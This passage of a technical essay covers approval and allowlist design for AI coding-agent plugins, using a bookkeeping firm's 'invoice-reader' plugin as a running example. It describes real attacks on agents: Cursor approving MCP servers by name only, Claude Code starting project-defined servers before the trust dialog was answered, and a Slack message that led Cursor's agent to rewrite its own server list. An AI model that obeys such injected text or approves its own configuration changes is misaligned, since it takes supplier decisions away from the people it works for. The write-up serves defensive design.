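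Critics of signing point out that a signed plugin can also be harmful. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16, which secretly copied users' email, with the same key as the fifteen versions before it. A key-continuity check would have passed, and a public log would have recorded the release like any other. For invoice-reader, a valid signature from the expected key lets the firm rule out a stranger without that key, but somebody still has to decide whether to run the developer's code.

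## Which changes should stop for approval

The firm could require its own approval for every new version of invoice-reader. Most requests would then be for bug fixes from a developer it already trusts, and each fix would have to wait for an answer. The Linux distributions Debian and openSUSE, the Android phone system and the Chrome browser have long faced the same choice. They all let ordinary updates through and stop only for particular changes.

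### What four older systems stop for

Debian's package manager, apt, fetches software from repositories, each of which has a Release file that gives its origin, codename and version. According to Debian's *apt-secure* manual page, the user must confirm any change to these details before apt applies further updates from the repository. Klode (2017), an apt developer, explained in *using 'devel' in sources.list causes apt-get update to fail* that the rule keeps people from switching to a new release by accident.

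This stop gives little protection against a stranger, who could take over a repository and leave its description unchanged. Debian relies on the signature on the Release file to protect against such a takeover. If a previously signed repository no longer has a valid signature, apt reports an error, even for users who allow unsigned repositories.

openSUSE's package manager, zypper, checks the vendor name that a builder writes into each package. The manual for its configuration file, libzypp's *zypp.conf*, says that by default zypper "will not replace packages of different vendors, unless you explicitly ask". The same default applies to upgrades of the whole system. Andres, in *Solver*, describes the test as "same vendor (not repository!)". Anyone can copy a vendor name, so signature checks are still needed to keep out impostors.

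Android distinguishes an app's developer, whose certificate must match at every update, from the store that installs the app. According to Android's *Configure and handle update ownership for apps*, before version 14 a second store could take over an app's updates without notifying the user. Now the first store can claim ownership of the updates, and other installers then need user action to update the app. This protection is off by default, and a store can claim it only when it first installs the app.

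OSNews reports that Android's dialog names both sources and warns that a user who accepts may get future updates from any source on the phone. One approval can therefore end the protection. A plugin client should record the newly approved source and keep checking updates against it.

Chrome bases approval on an extension's permissions. When an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome's *Permission warning guidelines* state that "the extension will be disabled until the user accepts the new permission". Some permissions trigger no warning. A member of Chrome's team, replying to Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025), said that an added permission causes no prompt if the user has already accepted a broader one. Oliver's *PSA*, a notice from the same team, adds that an extension can drop a permission and take it back in a later update without new consent. The rule also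 doesn't cover ownership, so a buyer who asks for no new permissions won't trigger it.

| System | What triggers the stop | What waits for the user |
|---|---|---|
| apt | A change in the repository's description | All updates from that repository |
| zypper | A different vendor | The affected package |
| Android 14 | A different installer, if the first one claimed ownership | That update |
| Chrome | A new permission that triggers a warning | The whole extension |

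The last column matters as much as the trigger. According to ZYpp's manual, zypper's update command lists the packages it won't install and updates the others. This is the best model for plugins because a question about invoice-reader doesn't delay a security fix for another plugin. It also keeps the firm's copy of invoice-reader working, whereas Chrome switches the extension off.

### Dependency confusion

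In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan got his code to run inside companies that had never chosen him as a supplier, by exploiting software that chooses between suppliers by version number alone. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and refer to them by name. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that a public package with the same name and a higher version number could be installed instead.

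The behaviour was a documented feature. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, notes that one option of pip, Python's package installer, checks both registries and takes the highest version. He says the affected companies paid Birsan over $130,000 in rewards. TechRadar's *Microsoft sounds the alarm over new 'dependency confusion' attack technique* reports that 35 companies were affected, including Netflix, PayPal and Microsoft. Nobody had to steal an account. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* attributes the problem to how people had configured their package managers.

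A version number can show which of two releases is newer only if both come from the same publisher, because each publisher sets its own numbers. Zypper has the same weakness if an administrator turns off its vendor check. It then installs the highest version "regardless of where it comes from", according to openSUSE's *SDB:Vendor change update*.

Searching the private registry first, and the public one only if the package isn't there, is safer, but SLSA (2024) says that this "works but is fragile" because every machine must be configured correctly. Astral's Python installer, uv, takes a package only from the first registry that has it, and the option to pick the best version from all registries has "unsafe" in its name. Microsoft (2021) changed its hosting service, Azure Artifacts, to block outside versions in some cases unless the customer allows them.

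GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends tying a company's package names to one registry, so that a misconfigured install fails with an error instead of fetching a stranger's package. The full identifier `invoice-reader@team-tools` similarly ties a plugin to one marketplace. Installing by the bare name `invoice-reader` removes that protection, and a client that then chose the highest version across all marketplaces would be open to the same kind of substitution attack.

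### The rule for plugins

Together, these systems suggest that an agent plugin update can proceed without approval only if its marketplace, location and verified controlling party are unchanged and it gives the plugin no new power. Any other update should wait until the approver decides.

The word "verified" covers lost signatures, which apt reports, so an unsigned update from a developer who has always signed also stops for approval.

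The client compares each update's source with the one the approver last accepted, which is recorded in the lock file. It ignores the catalogue's earlier listings. The table shows how this rule applies to invoice-reader.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer fixes a bug and signs with the remembered key | Proceeds |
| The contractor corrects the mistyped repository in the catalogue | Proceeds, because the entry again leads to the approved source |
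| The agent finds an invoice-reader in another marketplace | Stops: new marketplace, and probably a new location and party |
| The contractor points the entry to a different repository | Stops: new location |
| A new version adds a hook that runs after every file edit | Stops: new power |
| A new version sends currency queries to a different server address | Stops: new location for the server |
| A new version removes a hook | Proceeds |

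An update that proceeds without stopping for approval still has a different commit and content hash from those in the lock file. The approver can authorise the client in advance to record the new values whenever the rule's conditions hold. The client, not the agent, must record them. A firm with more to lose can instead approve each commit.

Powers are harder to define for plugins than for browser extensions. Chrome enforces a list of permissions, but Agent Plugins 1.0 has no permission model. A client would have to infer new powers from the package by looking for an added hook, MCP server, dependency or script, or a skill instruction to follow a new outside address. If an update restores a power that an earlier version dropped, the client should also treat that power as new, which Chrome doesn't do.

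Even a careful comparison of this kind will miss some changes. A plugin already runs with the user's rights, so its developer can send the agent to a folder it never opened before by rewriting one sentence in a skill, without adding any component. The rule would also have allowed the malicious postmark-mcp update, because the server could already send mail.

### A mirror, a handover and an outage

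When a plugin's files come from a mirror, the approved party can still control what they contain. Debian's signed checksums let apt reject files that a compromised mirror has altered. openSUSE's software can redirect downloads to the nearest mirror, but according to libzypp's manual, it excludes the repository's index, key and checksum files for security reasons. The client can treat a mirror of invoice-reader the same way. If the approved party supplies the hash and the mirror's files match it, the update may proceed. If the client relies on the mirror to determine which version is current, the mirror counts as a new location, and the client stops for approval.

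An approver can settle this once for a mirror the firm uses regularly. As a more general solution for Python, *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposes a way to declare that a project legitimately exists in more than one repository, so that installers can distinguish a declared copy from a stranger's package of the same name. The proposal has been accepted only provisionally.

When software passes to a new developer, Android lets the departing developer approve the change for every user, while openSUSE leaves the decision to the administrator. On Android, the departing developer uses the old key to endorse the successor's key. Android's *How app updates work* calls this proof of rotation. In openSUSE, the administrator lists in a file the vendor names that zypper should treat as equivalent. openSUSE's software once had a built-in rule that automatically treated "suse" and "opensuse" as the same vendor,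 but its developers disabled it.

The openSUSE approach suits plugins better because it leaves the choice to the approver. The developer's endorsement is still useful evidence, but it looks the same whether she has replaced her own key or given the plugin to someone else, so the client should stop for approval in both cases. Most developers rarely change keys, so this would add few interruptions.

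The danger in an outage is that the client moves on to the next source when one doesn't respond. uv used to do this after a failed login to a private registry, even though its default order was meant to prevent dependency confusion. Blue changed this in *Make uv’s first-index strategy more secure by default*, so that uv stops searching after a failed login. Zypper's manual similarly says that a system upgrade "must not continue" if a repository fails to refresh.

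GitHub warns that the same problem can arise when a company permanently removes an internal package. If the company's server then looks for that name in the public registry, an attacker can claim the name and supply their own package to any machine that still requests it. The contractor would create a similar risk by removing invoice-reader from team-tools if the firm's client then searched other sources for it. With the rule in place, the old laptop keeps its approved copy during an outage. The new laptop has no copy and must wait, unless the firm has already chosen a fallback.

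### The price of asking

Suppose an organisation uses 40 plugins and each gets an update every week. A client that asked about every update would produce

40 × 52 = 2,080 questions a year,

or eight per working day. Suppose also that five of those updates involve a change of source. The approver would then meet one such change in every 416 questions. Under the rule, the client would ask about those five and let the other updates from verified parties through, unless they added a power. The figure of five is an assumption, but even fifty source changes would mean only about one question a week.

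Asking for approval of new powers could easily produce more prompts than asking for approval of new sources. If one update in fifty added a hook or a server, the client would ask about 42 updates a year. Some of those additions would be accidental. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, complained that Chrome had disabled his extension after a small bug fix that, he believed, requested no new permissions. A member of Chrome's team found that the release had added access to `localhost`, an address for the user's own machine that developers commonly use for testing. Chrome had applied its rule correctly, but users lost the extension until they accepted a permission it probably didn't need.

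Waiting for approval also delays updates. If the approver took two days to answer each request, a plugin with weekly updates would be out of date for two days in every seven. The delay is usually harmless, but once a security fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw in older copies. Android cites protection from security issues as a reason to keep apps up to date, and the same reason applies to plugins.

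Requiring approval for routine updates would delay them and gain the organisation little. During the November attacks on GitHub, malicious code came from the correct accounts, so an approver would have seen an ordinary update from a known developer and probably accepted it. A client that waited a day before taking any new commit would have avoided the attacks that lasted only minutes, without asking anyone for approval, but it would also have received every security fix a day late.

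Asking people to approve harmless changes also encourages them to turn the check off. In a 2025 bug report to Debian, a user who had run its testing version for about 15 years described getting the same error at every stable release. The releases come about two years apart, and each time the user had forgotten the option that accepts the change. According to Launchpad's *Add option to explicitly accept repository changes*, the graphical package manager Synaptic made this worse by reporting the error without offering a way to accept the change.

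YunoHost, a system for running home servers, accepts such changes without asking. Aubin (2022), in *tools_update*, added the option for this to its standard update command "to prevent the classic nightmare" when Debian relabels a release. The command now accepts unexpected changes along with routine ones. In openSUSE Forums' *How should one update from the commandline?*, a user had put zypper's vendor override into an all-in-one update command, and 185 packages were about to change vendor in one run. These cases show that a single setting can remove a check, but not how often people bypass such checks.

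Software makers may also avoid asking for approval by updating less. e Foundation's draft change *disable "update apps from other store" feature on 14+* would stop its app store from updating other stores' apps in the background, because Android's consent dialog interfered. The store handles consent only when the user starts an update by hand, so a security fix may not be installed until then.

The hardest case for the rule is a release that both fixes a security flaw and adds a new power. The client has to hold the release for approval, which leaves the firm with a version that attackers may know how to exploit. The developer can prevent this by publishing the fix separately, so that it goes through immediately. Otherwise, the firm can disable the plugin until the approver decides.

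## What a valid approval requires

When the bookkeeping firm's agent finds an invoice-reader in another marketplace, the client should ask for approval before installing it. This protects the firm only if the person who answers has the authority to approve the installation and can see what they are approving. In 2025, researchers showed that two widely used coding tools could run code the user had never approved, one because an old approval still counted and the other because the code ran before the user answered.

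A valid approval meets six conditions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The approver is entitled to decide | Whoever happens to be at the keyboard chooses the firm's supplier |
| The decision comes before anything loads | The plugin has already run when the approver refuses |
| The approval names the exact source and content | One "yes" covers whatever the name later refers to |
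| The prompt shows what changed | A new publisher looks like a routine update |
| Neither the agent nor the plugin can give or word the approval | A plugin can approve itself, or describe itself as safe |
| The approval lapses when the approved facts change | An old decision authorises new code |

A client can't determine on its own whether the first condition is met, because it can only detect whose account is in use. The firm has to specify that the owner, or the contractor on her behalf, chooses sources. Refusing a source doesn't require that authority, so the bookkeeper can safely turn down a new invoice-reader, but the decision to accept one should go to the owner.

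### Cursor recorded only a name

A project's configuration file lists each MCP server by name, with the command that starts it. In 2025 the code editor Cursor asked the user to approve each server the first time it appeared in a project. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the name alone. If someone later put a different command under the same name, Cursor ran it without asking every time the user opened the project.

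The attacker needed write access to the shared repository or to the file on the user's machine. According to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the vulnerability record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4. A careful user had no defence, because the command was harmless when Cursor asked for approval. Cursor should have compared the command it was about to run with the one the user had accepted.

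Check Point, the security company where Charikov and colleagues work, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now brings back the approval prompt, and the server can't start until the user accepts the change.

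With an exact comparison, the client will sometimes ask about a harmless edit, but it doesn't have to judge which edits matter. However, if the command starts the newest version of an npm package, the package can change while the configuration stays the same, and a check of the configuration alone would miss the change. The approval therefore also has to cover the package's exact version or content hash.

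Claude Code's marketplaces could have a similar problem, because a plugin's full identifier specifies its marketplace only by name. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map* lists one error for a marketplace that is "already added from a different source" and another for a marketplace whose source doesn't match the entry in the user's or organisation's settings. These messages suggest that Claude Code now blocks at least some attempts to replace the contractor's team-tools with a stranger's. However, Anthropic's documentation elsewhere says the second marketplace simply replaces the first.

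### Claude Code acted before the user answered

A project folder can contain settings for Claude Code, including hooks and MCP servers, and anyone who can commit to the project can edit them. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways this question failed to protect the user.

The best-known failure is CVE-2025-59536. A project could define an MCP server and include a setting that approved it, so the project approved its own server. Claude Code then started the server before the user could read the trust dialog. In the researchers' test, a calculator, used as a harmless stand-in, opened while the dialog was still unanswered, so refusing would have made no difference. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September 2025, so that a project's servers can't start before the user approves. INCIBE's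 *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and lists Claude Code 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

In the second case, the user did answer before any code ran. According to the dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected another question first. Instead, a hook from the project ran as soon as they accepted. The wording was at fault, because nobody reading it would have known that they were approving the hook. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a more explicit warning.

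In the third failure, a project setting could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and the client began sending them, with the user's access key, while the dialog was still open. This involved no code from the project. Since 28 December 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user to accept before sending such requests. A plugin client also needs to wait for approval before it contacts a new plugin's remote server. If it contacted the server earlier to list the plugin's tools in the approval prompt, the server's operator would receive a request from the firm before anyone had approved the plugin.

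Today, according to Anthropic, the settings in a project's shared file take effect at different times depending on what they do.

| Setting in the shared project file | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Rules that forbid an action or require a question | At once |
| Rules that allow actions, additional marketplaces, and most environment variables | After each user trusts the folder |
| Permission modes that skip most or all questions | Never |

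This division is sensible because a stranger's restriction can be a nuisance but doesn't give the stranger any power. The last row reflects a recent change. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could turn on the mode that skips permission questions.

### What trusting a folder authorises

Claude Code now waits for the user's answer, but a single answer still covers many decisions. In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI compared how four command-line agents ask the user to trust a folder. Its *TrustFall* (2026) reports that all four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, and that all four preselected "yes".

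| Agent | Warns about MCP servers | Names each server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Claude Code's dialog asked whether the user had created or trusted the project, and said that the agent could read, edit and execute files "here". But an MCP server runs with all the user's rights, including outside the folder. Earlier versions had warned that the project's configuration could run code, and had let the user trust the folder with its MCP servers turned off. According to Adversa AI, version 2.1 removed both. The explicit wording that Anthropic introduced after the hooks report therefore seems to have lasted less than a year.

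Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model. It considers the folder dialog the security boundary and holds that someone who accepts it consents to the project's whole configuration. This position has some merit, because a developer who trusts a project will usually run its code anyway, and that code has the same rights as an MCP server. One clear boundary is also easier to maintain than many partial ones.

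Adversa AI objects that users can't tell from the dialog what they are agreeing to, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic has drawn the boundary. For plugins, this is a better argument than disputing the boundary, because trusting the people who wrote a project is different from choosing another plugin supplier. A bookkeeper might open a folder of invoice templates just to read them, with no intention of running a program.

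A project can also propose plugins from a new source by declaring marketplaces under the key `extraKnownMarketplaces` in its shared settings. Claude Code ignores these until the user trusts the folder. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code then prompts the user to install the marketplaces and their plugins. The documentation map also lists a message for a plugin that a project has enabled but the user hasn't installed. Trusting a folder therefore probably doesn't install a plugin by itself, but it does let the project propose one to a user who has just been told to trust the folder the proposal came from. The second prompt is a safeguard only if it names the new source and the user can refuse it without giving up the project.

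Adversa AI proposes that a project's own files should not be able to approve its servers, that each new server should need a separate approval, and that the preselected answer should be no. The same rules would suit the marketplaces and plugins that a project proposes.

### Trust that outlives the folder's contents

Folder trust also tends to outlast the facts it was based on. In the code editor Zed, a decision to trust a project persists after a restart. IBM's *Workspace trust* explains that users of the company's coding assistant, Bob, can trust a parent folder and so automatically trust every folder inside it. A project downloaded into that parent folder a month later would presumably be trusted too, even though the user had not seen it when granting trust.

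Anthropic says that Claude Code applies most edits to settings files, including edits to hooks, to a running session without a restart. Suppose the bookkeeper trusted the template folder in May and a colleague adds a hook to it in October. The next download of the project adds the hook to the bookkeeper's copy, and the trust from May seems to cover it. The effect resembles the Cursor flaw, though under Anthropic's model the user consented to the project's configuration in general, not to one version of it. Codex is stricter because it ties trust to a hook's current definition.

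For a trusted project, a client could compute one hash over the parts of the configuration that grant power, such as hooks, MCP servers, marketplaces and plugins, and ask the user for approval again only when that hash changes. The user would then be asked about a new marketplace but not about an edit to an invoice template. Asking after every edit would be impractical, because the files in an active project change all day.

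Some tools let users look at a project before deciding whether to trust it. Zed opens every new project in a restricted mode that blocks it from downloading or running anything specified in the project's settings, though tools the user has installed globally still work. Gemini CLI scans the folder first, and its dialog lists the project's commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills, along with any settings that would override the user's own, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. This is the most informative of these designs, but Google leaves the feature off by default.

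### Keeping the agent out of the decision

An agent that can edit its own configuration may be able to approve a source without answering a prompt. The security company Tenable describes a second Cursor flaw from 2025, called CurXecute, in which a message on the chat service Slack could lead the agent to change its list of MCP servers. Cursor showed the edit to the user as a suggestion but ran the new command before the user could reject it, so the agent had in effect made the decision for an outsider.

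A client can prevent an agent from approving plugin changes itself by storing approvals where the agent can't write and accepting answers only through a channel the agent can't operate. A button in the client's own window works if the agent can't control the mouse. If the agent can fully control the computer, the approver should answer on another device or account.

The client must also write the approval prompt itself. If the prompt reproduces the plugin's own description, a hostile publisher can use it to reassure the approver, just as one added sentence swayed most of the models in Saha and colleagues' tests. The description can also influence an agent's summary, because the agent has read it. The agent's reasons may still help the approver, but they should appear below the facts and be labeled as the agent's.

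### Two prompts for invoice-reader

The firm's new laptop can't install invoice-reader from team-tools, and the agent proposes a plugin of the same name from a marketplace called office-extras. A client could put the question to the owner like this:

```text
Install plugin?

[ Yes ]   [ No ]
```

The owner remembers choosing invoice-reader and has invoices waiting, so "Yes" is the natural answer. The prompt doesn't mention the new publisher, so the owner can't have agreed to it. A better prompt sets the proposed plugin beside the approved one:

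```text
INVOICE-READER WOULD COME FROM A DIFFERENT PUBLISHER

APPROVED ON 2 NOVEMBER 2026
  Marketplace:  team-tools
  Source:       GitHub: example-developer/invoice-reader
  Publisher:    example-developer (account 5550142)
  Version:      1.2.0, commit 4b7e...c19a
  Powers:       skills; server "currency-rates"

PROPOSED NOW
  Marketplace:  office-extras                            NEW
  Source:       GitHub: example-newcomer/invoice-reader  NEW
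  Publisher:    example-newcomer (account 5559317)       NEW
  Version:      3.0.0, commit d18c...77f2                NEW
  Powers:       skills; server "currency-rates";
                a hook that runs after every file edit   NEW

Either version runs with all of your rights on this computer.

Reason for this request: team-tools lists a repository
that does not exist.

[ Do not install ]  (selected)
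[ Approve this exact version from this publisher ]
```

The owner doesn't need to read code to answer this. She has never heard of example-newcomer, so she keeps the selected answer and calls the contractor. He sees from the last line of the request that he mistyped the repository, and corrects it. The laptop then installs the approved plugin without another question, because the plugin's source hasn't changed.

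A valid approval depends as much on the order of events as on the prompt's wording. The client fetches and hashes the proposed files without running them, as in any verified install, and only then shows the prompt. If the owner approves, the client loads those same files, because the publisher could supply different ones if the client downloaded the plugin again. The client stores the accepted values in the lock file, and any later difference from them cancels the approval.

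The list of powers is the least reliable part of the prompt, because a reworded skill can do more without adding any component. The line about the user's rights keeps the owner from reading a short list as a limit on what the plugin can do. The prompt doesn't show whether example-newcomer is honest. Before approving the plugin, she still has to find out who the publisher is and have someone examine the files.

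### When nobody is there to answer

Agents increasingly work at night or on servers, where an approval prompt would wait for hours, so some clients proceed without one. Adversa AI examined Claude Code in continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests proposed code changes. The trust dialog never appears there because there is no window to show it in, and Anthropic's official GitHub integration turns on the project's MCP servers automatically. A stranger's proposed change can therefore start these servers before anyone has reviewed the change. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on reviewed code and keeping valuable passwords off the machines that run it.

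Mistakes in settings files are a smaller example. Anthropic says that in an interactive session, Claude Code reports a broken file and lets the user fix it, exit, or continue without it. A non-interactive run shows no dialog. It skips the faulty part and continues, unless the file belongs to the organisation's managed settings. If the faulty part was a rule forbidding some action, the run might continue without that rule and nobody would notice at the time.

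In other cases, Claude Code refuses to proceed. The documentation map lists an error for a test run that finds an untrusted plugin directory and "cannot stop to ask you about it", and another for a background session in an untrusted workspace. Returning an error is right in both cases because the lack of an answer should count as a refusal.

When an organisation sends a new hook to its machines through Anthropic's servers, an interactive session waits for the developer to accept it. But Anthropic says that in a session running inside another program, such as a code editor, the hook applies for the current run. The change is still not silent, because an administrator has already approved it. Asking the developer as well is a useful second check in case someone has broken into the administrator's account.

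When an unattended agent encounters an unapproved change of source, it should keep using the approved version if it has a verified copy. The firm's old laptop can therefore still process the invoices overnight. If there is no such copy, as on the new laptop, the agent should stop the work that needs the plugin and continue with the rest. In both cases, the client queues a request for the approver with the same facts as the longer prompt.

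A queued request should never become an approval just because time has passed. Otherwise an attacker could submit a request before a holiday and wait for it to go through. When the approver answers, the client has to check that the proposed source and files still match the request, since they may have changed while it was waiting. If fifty machines request the same plugin from the same source, the client can combine their requests into one, provided every hash matches.

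Stopping has drawbacks, which are sometimes serious. If the firm must file its tax return by midnight, a missing plugin could lead to a fine. The owner can prepare by approving a fallback source in advance or keeping a verified copy of invoice-reader on a second machine. Letting the agent choose a source at 11 p.m. would also meet the deadline, but it would give an unknown publisher access to the firm's accounts while nobody was watching.

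### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts may start accepting them without reading. Microsoft (2021) acknowledged that users of its code editor VS Code disliked the large trust dialog that appeared for each new folder. Its designers had first tried starting the editor in a restricted mode and asking for trust as late as possible through a small notification, but they later chose a dialog that blocks the window. Adversa AI says that developers click through such prompts "dozens of times a week", but gives no measurements.

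The useful measure of how well people answer approval prompts is how often they accept a change that they would have refused if they had understood it. Complaints are evidence only that the prompts are annoying, and a high acceptance rate is expected wherever most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in twenty is harmful. An approver who refuses exactly the harmful requests accepts 95 per cent of all requests. An approver who reads nothing and refuses one request in twenty at random has the same acceptance rate, but accepts 95 per cent of the harmful requests.

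The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Few participants noticed that their agent was compromised, which is good evidence that firms shouldn't rely on users to spot an attack unaided. But the experiment didn't test how people respond to a prompt that tells them what changed.

A common proposal is to show fewer prompts and make each one more specific. The organisation with 40 plugins in the earlier example would see about 47 questions a year, of which five concern a new source, instead of 2,080. This certainly saves time. Whether it improves the decisions depends on how many prompts the approver reads:

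source changes examined = 5 × share of prompts read

If the approver reads a tenth of the prompts under either arrangement, they can expect to examine 0.5 source changes a year. If having fewer prompts raises that share to 80 per cent, the number rises to four. The case for fewer prompts therefore depends on people reading more carefully when asked less often. That is plausible, although people can also struggle with a question they rarely see, as the forgetful Debian user did.

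The argument for specific prompts is supported more by logic than by measurement. An owner who sees only "Install plugin?" can't tell that the publisher is new and refuse for that reason, so an informed decision requires naming the publisher. That may not be enough, since a longer prompt takes more effort to read. Adversa AI compared the wording of the four agents' dialogs, but didn't test whether people using Gemini CLI, which names each server, refuse harmful projects more often than people using the others.

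Making refusal the default is worth doing even if neither assumption holds. In all four agents that Adversa AI tested, pressing Enter without reading accepts the project. With the longer invoice-reader prompt, pressing Enter keeps the approved source. Users might eventually learn to select the other answer just as automatically, particularly if most requests were legitimate.

A software maker could test this by randomly showing similar users one of the two invoice-reader prompts. Some of the publisher changes would be harmless, and others would be ones a careful approver would refuse. The test would have to count mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals, because a prompt that frightened people into refusing every change would stop every attack, but the firm would also lose a plugin whenever one trustworthy developer handed it over to another.

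## Organisation-wide limits on plugin sources

An organisation can avoid many approval prompts by deciding in advance which marketplaces its agents may use. If the bookkeeping firm's client refuses every marketplace except team-tools, nobody is asked to approve a stranger's invoice-reader. In Claude Code, an administrator sets this in managed settings, which users can't override.

### Three settings in Claude Code

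The allowlist is called `strictKnownMarketplaces`. Anthropic gives it three possible states:

| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| Not set (the default) | Users can add any marketplace |
| Empty list | Claude Code refuses every marketplace, including Anthropic's official one |
| List of sources | Claude Code accepts only marketplaces that match an entry |

A second setting, `blockedMarketplaces`, lists sources to refuse. It works against a marketplace already known to be harmful, but an attacker can publish the same files from a new account. If a source is on both lists, Claude Code refuses it.

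The third setting, `extraKnownMarketplaces`, registers a marketplace on each machine so that users don't have to add it themselves. An allowlist permits a marketplace but doesn't register it, so an administrator usually needs both settings. When a project's shared settings contain this key, Claude Code adds the marketplace once the user trusts the folder, and Anthropic's current documentation says it does so without a separate prompt. An allowlist in managed settings prevents a project from adding an unapproved marketplace this way.

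The firm's policy could look like this:

```json
{
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "example-contractor/team-tools" }
  ],
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "team-tools": {
      "source": { "source": "github", "repo": "example-contractor/team-tools" }
    }
  }
}
```

The two source entries have to be identical. Atlan, a data company that distributes its own Claude Code plugins, warns administrators that setting a branch or tag in only one entry is a misconfiguration, not a partial pin.

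### How Claude Code matches a source

| Allowlist entry | What it permits |
|---|---|
| One GitHub repository | That repository, with the same branch or tag and the same path as the entry |
| `owner/*` | Every repository under one GitHub account |
| A web address | Exactly that address |
| A host pattern | Any marketplace on a matching server |
| A path pattern | Any marketplace in a matching local folder |

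Claude Code compares web addresses literally, so it treats two addresses as different if only one ends in a slash or in `.git`, or if one begins with `ssh://` and the other with `https://`. A mismatch in an allowlist blocks a legitimate marketplace, which someone will probably report, but a mismatch in a blocklist would let a hostile marketplace through unnoticed. Since version 2.1.232, Claude Code has ignored the `.git` ending when it compares a git repository's address with the blocklist.

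Patterns are easier to maintain but can permit too much. Anthropic recommends a host pattern for a company's own git server, where the company decides who has an account. A host pattern for github.com would permit a marketplace from anyone on GitHub. A path pattern that accepts every folder is also risky if the agent can run shell commands, because the agent could download a stranger's marketplace and add it from the disk.

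Even an exact entry identifies only an address, not who controls it. If the contractor gave up his GitHub account name and a stranger claimed it, the stranger's team-tools would match the entry. The entry also can't fix the catalogue to one commit, because Anthropic lets a marketplace source specify a branch or tag, both of which can move, but not a commit hash.

### What happens when the agent tries office-extras

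Claude Code checks the lists when someone adds a marketplace, installs or updates a plugin, or refreshes a catalogue, and during automatic updates. It does this before contacting the network or reading the marketplace's files. In an older copy of Anthropic's settings reference, the allowlist applied only when someone added a marketplace, so old clients may not make all these checks. Administrators can use the managed setting `requiredMinimumVersion` to keep outdated clients from starting.

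When the agent on the firm's new laptop tries to add office-extras from the shell, Claude Code checks its address against the firm's list, finds no match and refuses without downloading anything. The agent then has to report that invoice-reader is unavailable.

The result is the same if the stranger's catalogue is also named team-tools, because Claude Code compares addresses, not names. If someone had added office-extras before the firm introduced the policy, Claude Code would refuse to install or update plugins from it, but wouldn't remove copies already installed. The contractor should therefore remove old marketplaces from each machine. According to Anthropic, this also uninstalls their plugins.

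### Which policy applies

Managed settings override user settings, project settings and command-line options, so neither the bookkeeper nor a project file can add office-extras to the firm's allowlist.

Managed settings can themselves come from several places. Anthropic ranks them in this order:

1. remote settings, from the claude.ai admin console or an organisation's own gateway;
2. device management, through a macOS profile or the machine-wide part of the Windows registry;
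3. a file called `managed-settings.json` in a system directory;
4. the user's part of the Windows registry, which the user can edit.

By default, Claude Code uses the first of these policy sources that contains any policy setting and ignores most settings in the rest. Suppose the contractor puts the firm's allowlist in the file, and the owner later uses the admin console to choose a default model. The console's policy now outranks the file but contains no allowlist. Anthropic's named exceptions do not include the marketplace lists, so users could again add any marketplace. Claude Code shows no warning, but its `/status` command lists the policy sources it has skipped.

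Administrators can instead configure Claude Code to merge the sources. This adds permission rules and hooks from lower-ranked sources to the policy, so Anthropic advises it only where an administrator controls all the sources. A simpler option is to put the same marketplace lists in every source the firm uses, so that it doesn't matter which one applies.

Managed settings also take effect at different times depending on their source. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code requests remote settings at startup and then every hour, checks device-management policies every 30 minutes, and reloads the settings file when it changes. By default, it doesn't wait for the remote settings before it starts. The firm's new laptop has no stored copy of them, so its first session could begin without the allowlist. `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch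 the remote settings. To cover the first session, the firm would have to deliver that setting through device management or a file, since the remote settings wouldn't have arrived yet.

Errors in the policy have different effects:

- If the file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code refuses to start.
- If the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator's policy is present, sessions start without any policy.
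- Before version 2.1.277, a single invalid entry made Claude Code discard the whole marketplace list.

A contractor who made the file's permissions too strict, or mistyped one entry on an old client, could have removed the restriction by accident. After each change, he should check `/status` and try to add an unapproved marketplace on a test machine.

### Sessions that don't read the device's policy

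A policy on the laptop covers Claude Code in the terminal, in code editors and in the Code tab of Anthropic's desktop app. Several other kinds of session run elsewhere or read different sources. One is Cowork, an Anthropic product for general office tasks that runs on Claude Code.

| Session | Policy that Claude Code reads |
|---|---|
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Remote settings only |
| Cloud session in the organisation's own environment | Remote settings; by default, the file in the machine image only if they contain no policy |
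| Cowork on the user's machine | Device management and the file, but not settings from the admin console |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine, or running remotely | Neither the device's policy nor settings from the admin console |

An allowlist on the firm's laptops therefore wouldn't apply to a cloud session, and one in the admin console wouldn't apply to Claude Code in a Cowork session. Anthropic partly fills this gap on its servers. Its *Manage plugins for your organization* explains that the console's lists also apply when someone adds a marketplace from a git repository in Claude, Claude Desktop or Cowork.

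This server-side check is narrower than the one in Claude Code. It doesn't re-examine marketplaces added before the lists were set, and it doesn't cover plugins that users upload as files. It also always permits marketplaces built by Anthropic, whereas an empty allowlist in Claude Code blocks even the official one. To stop uploads, an administrator has to turn off user-created skills.

### Copilot, Cursor and Codex

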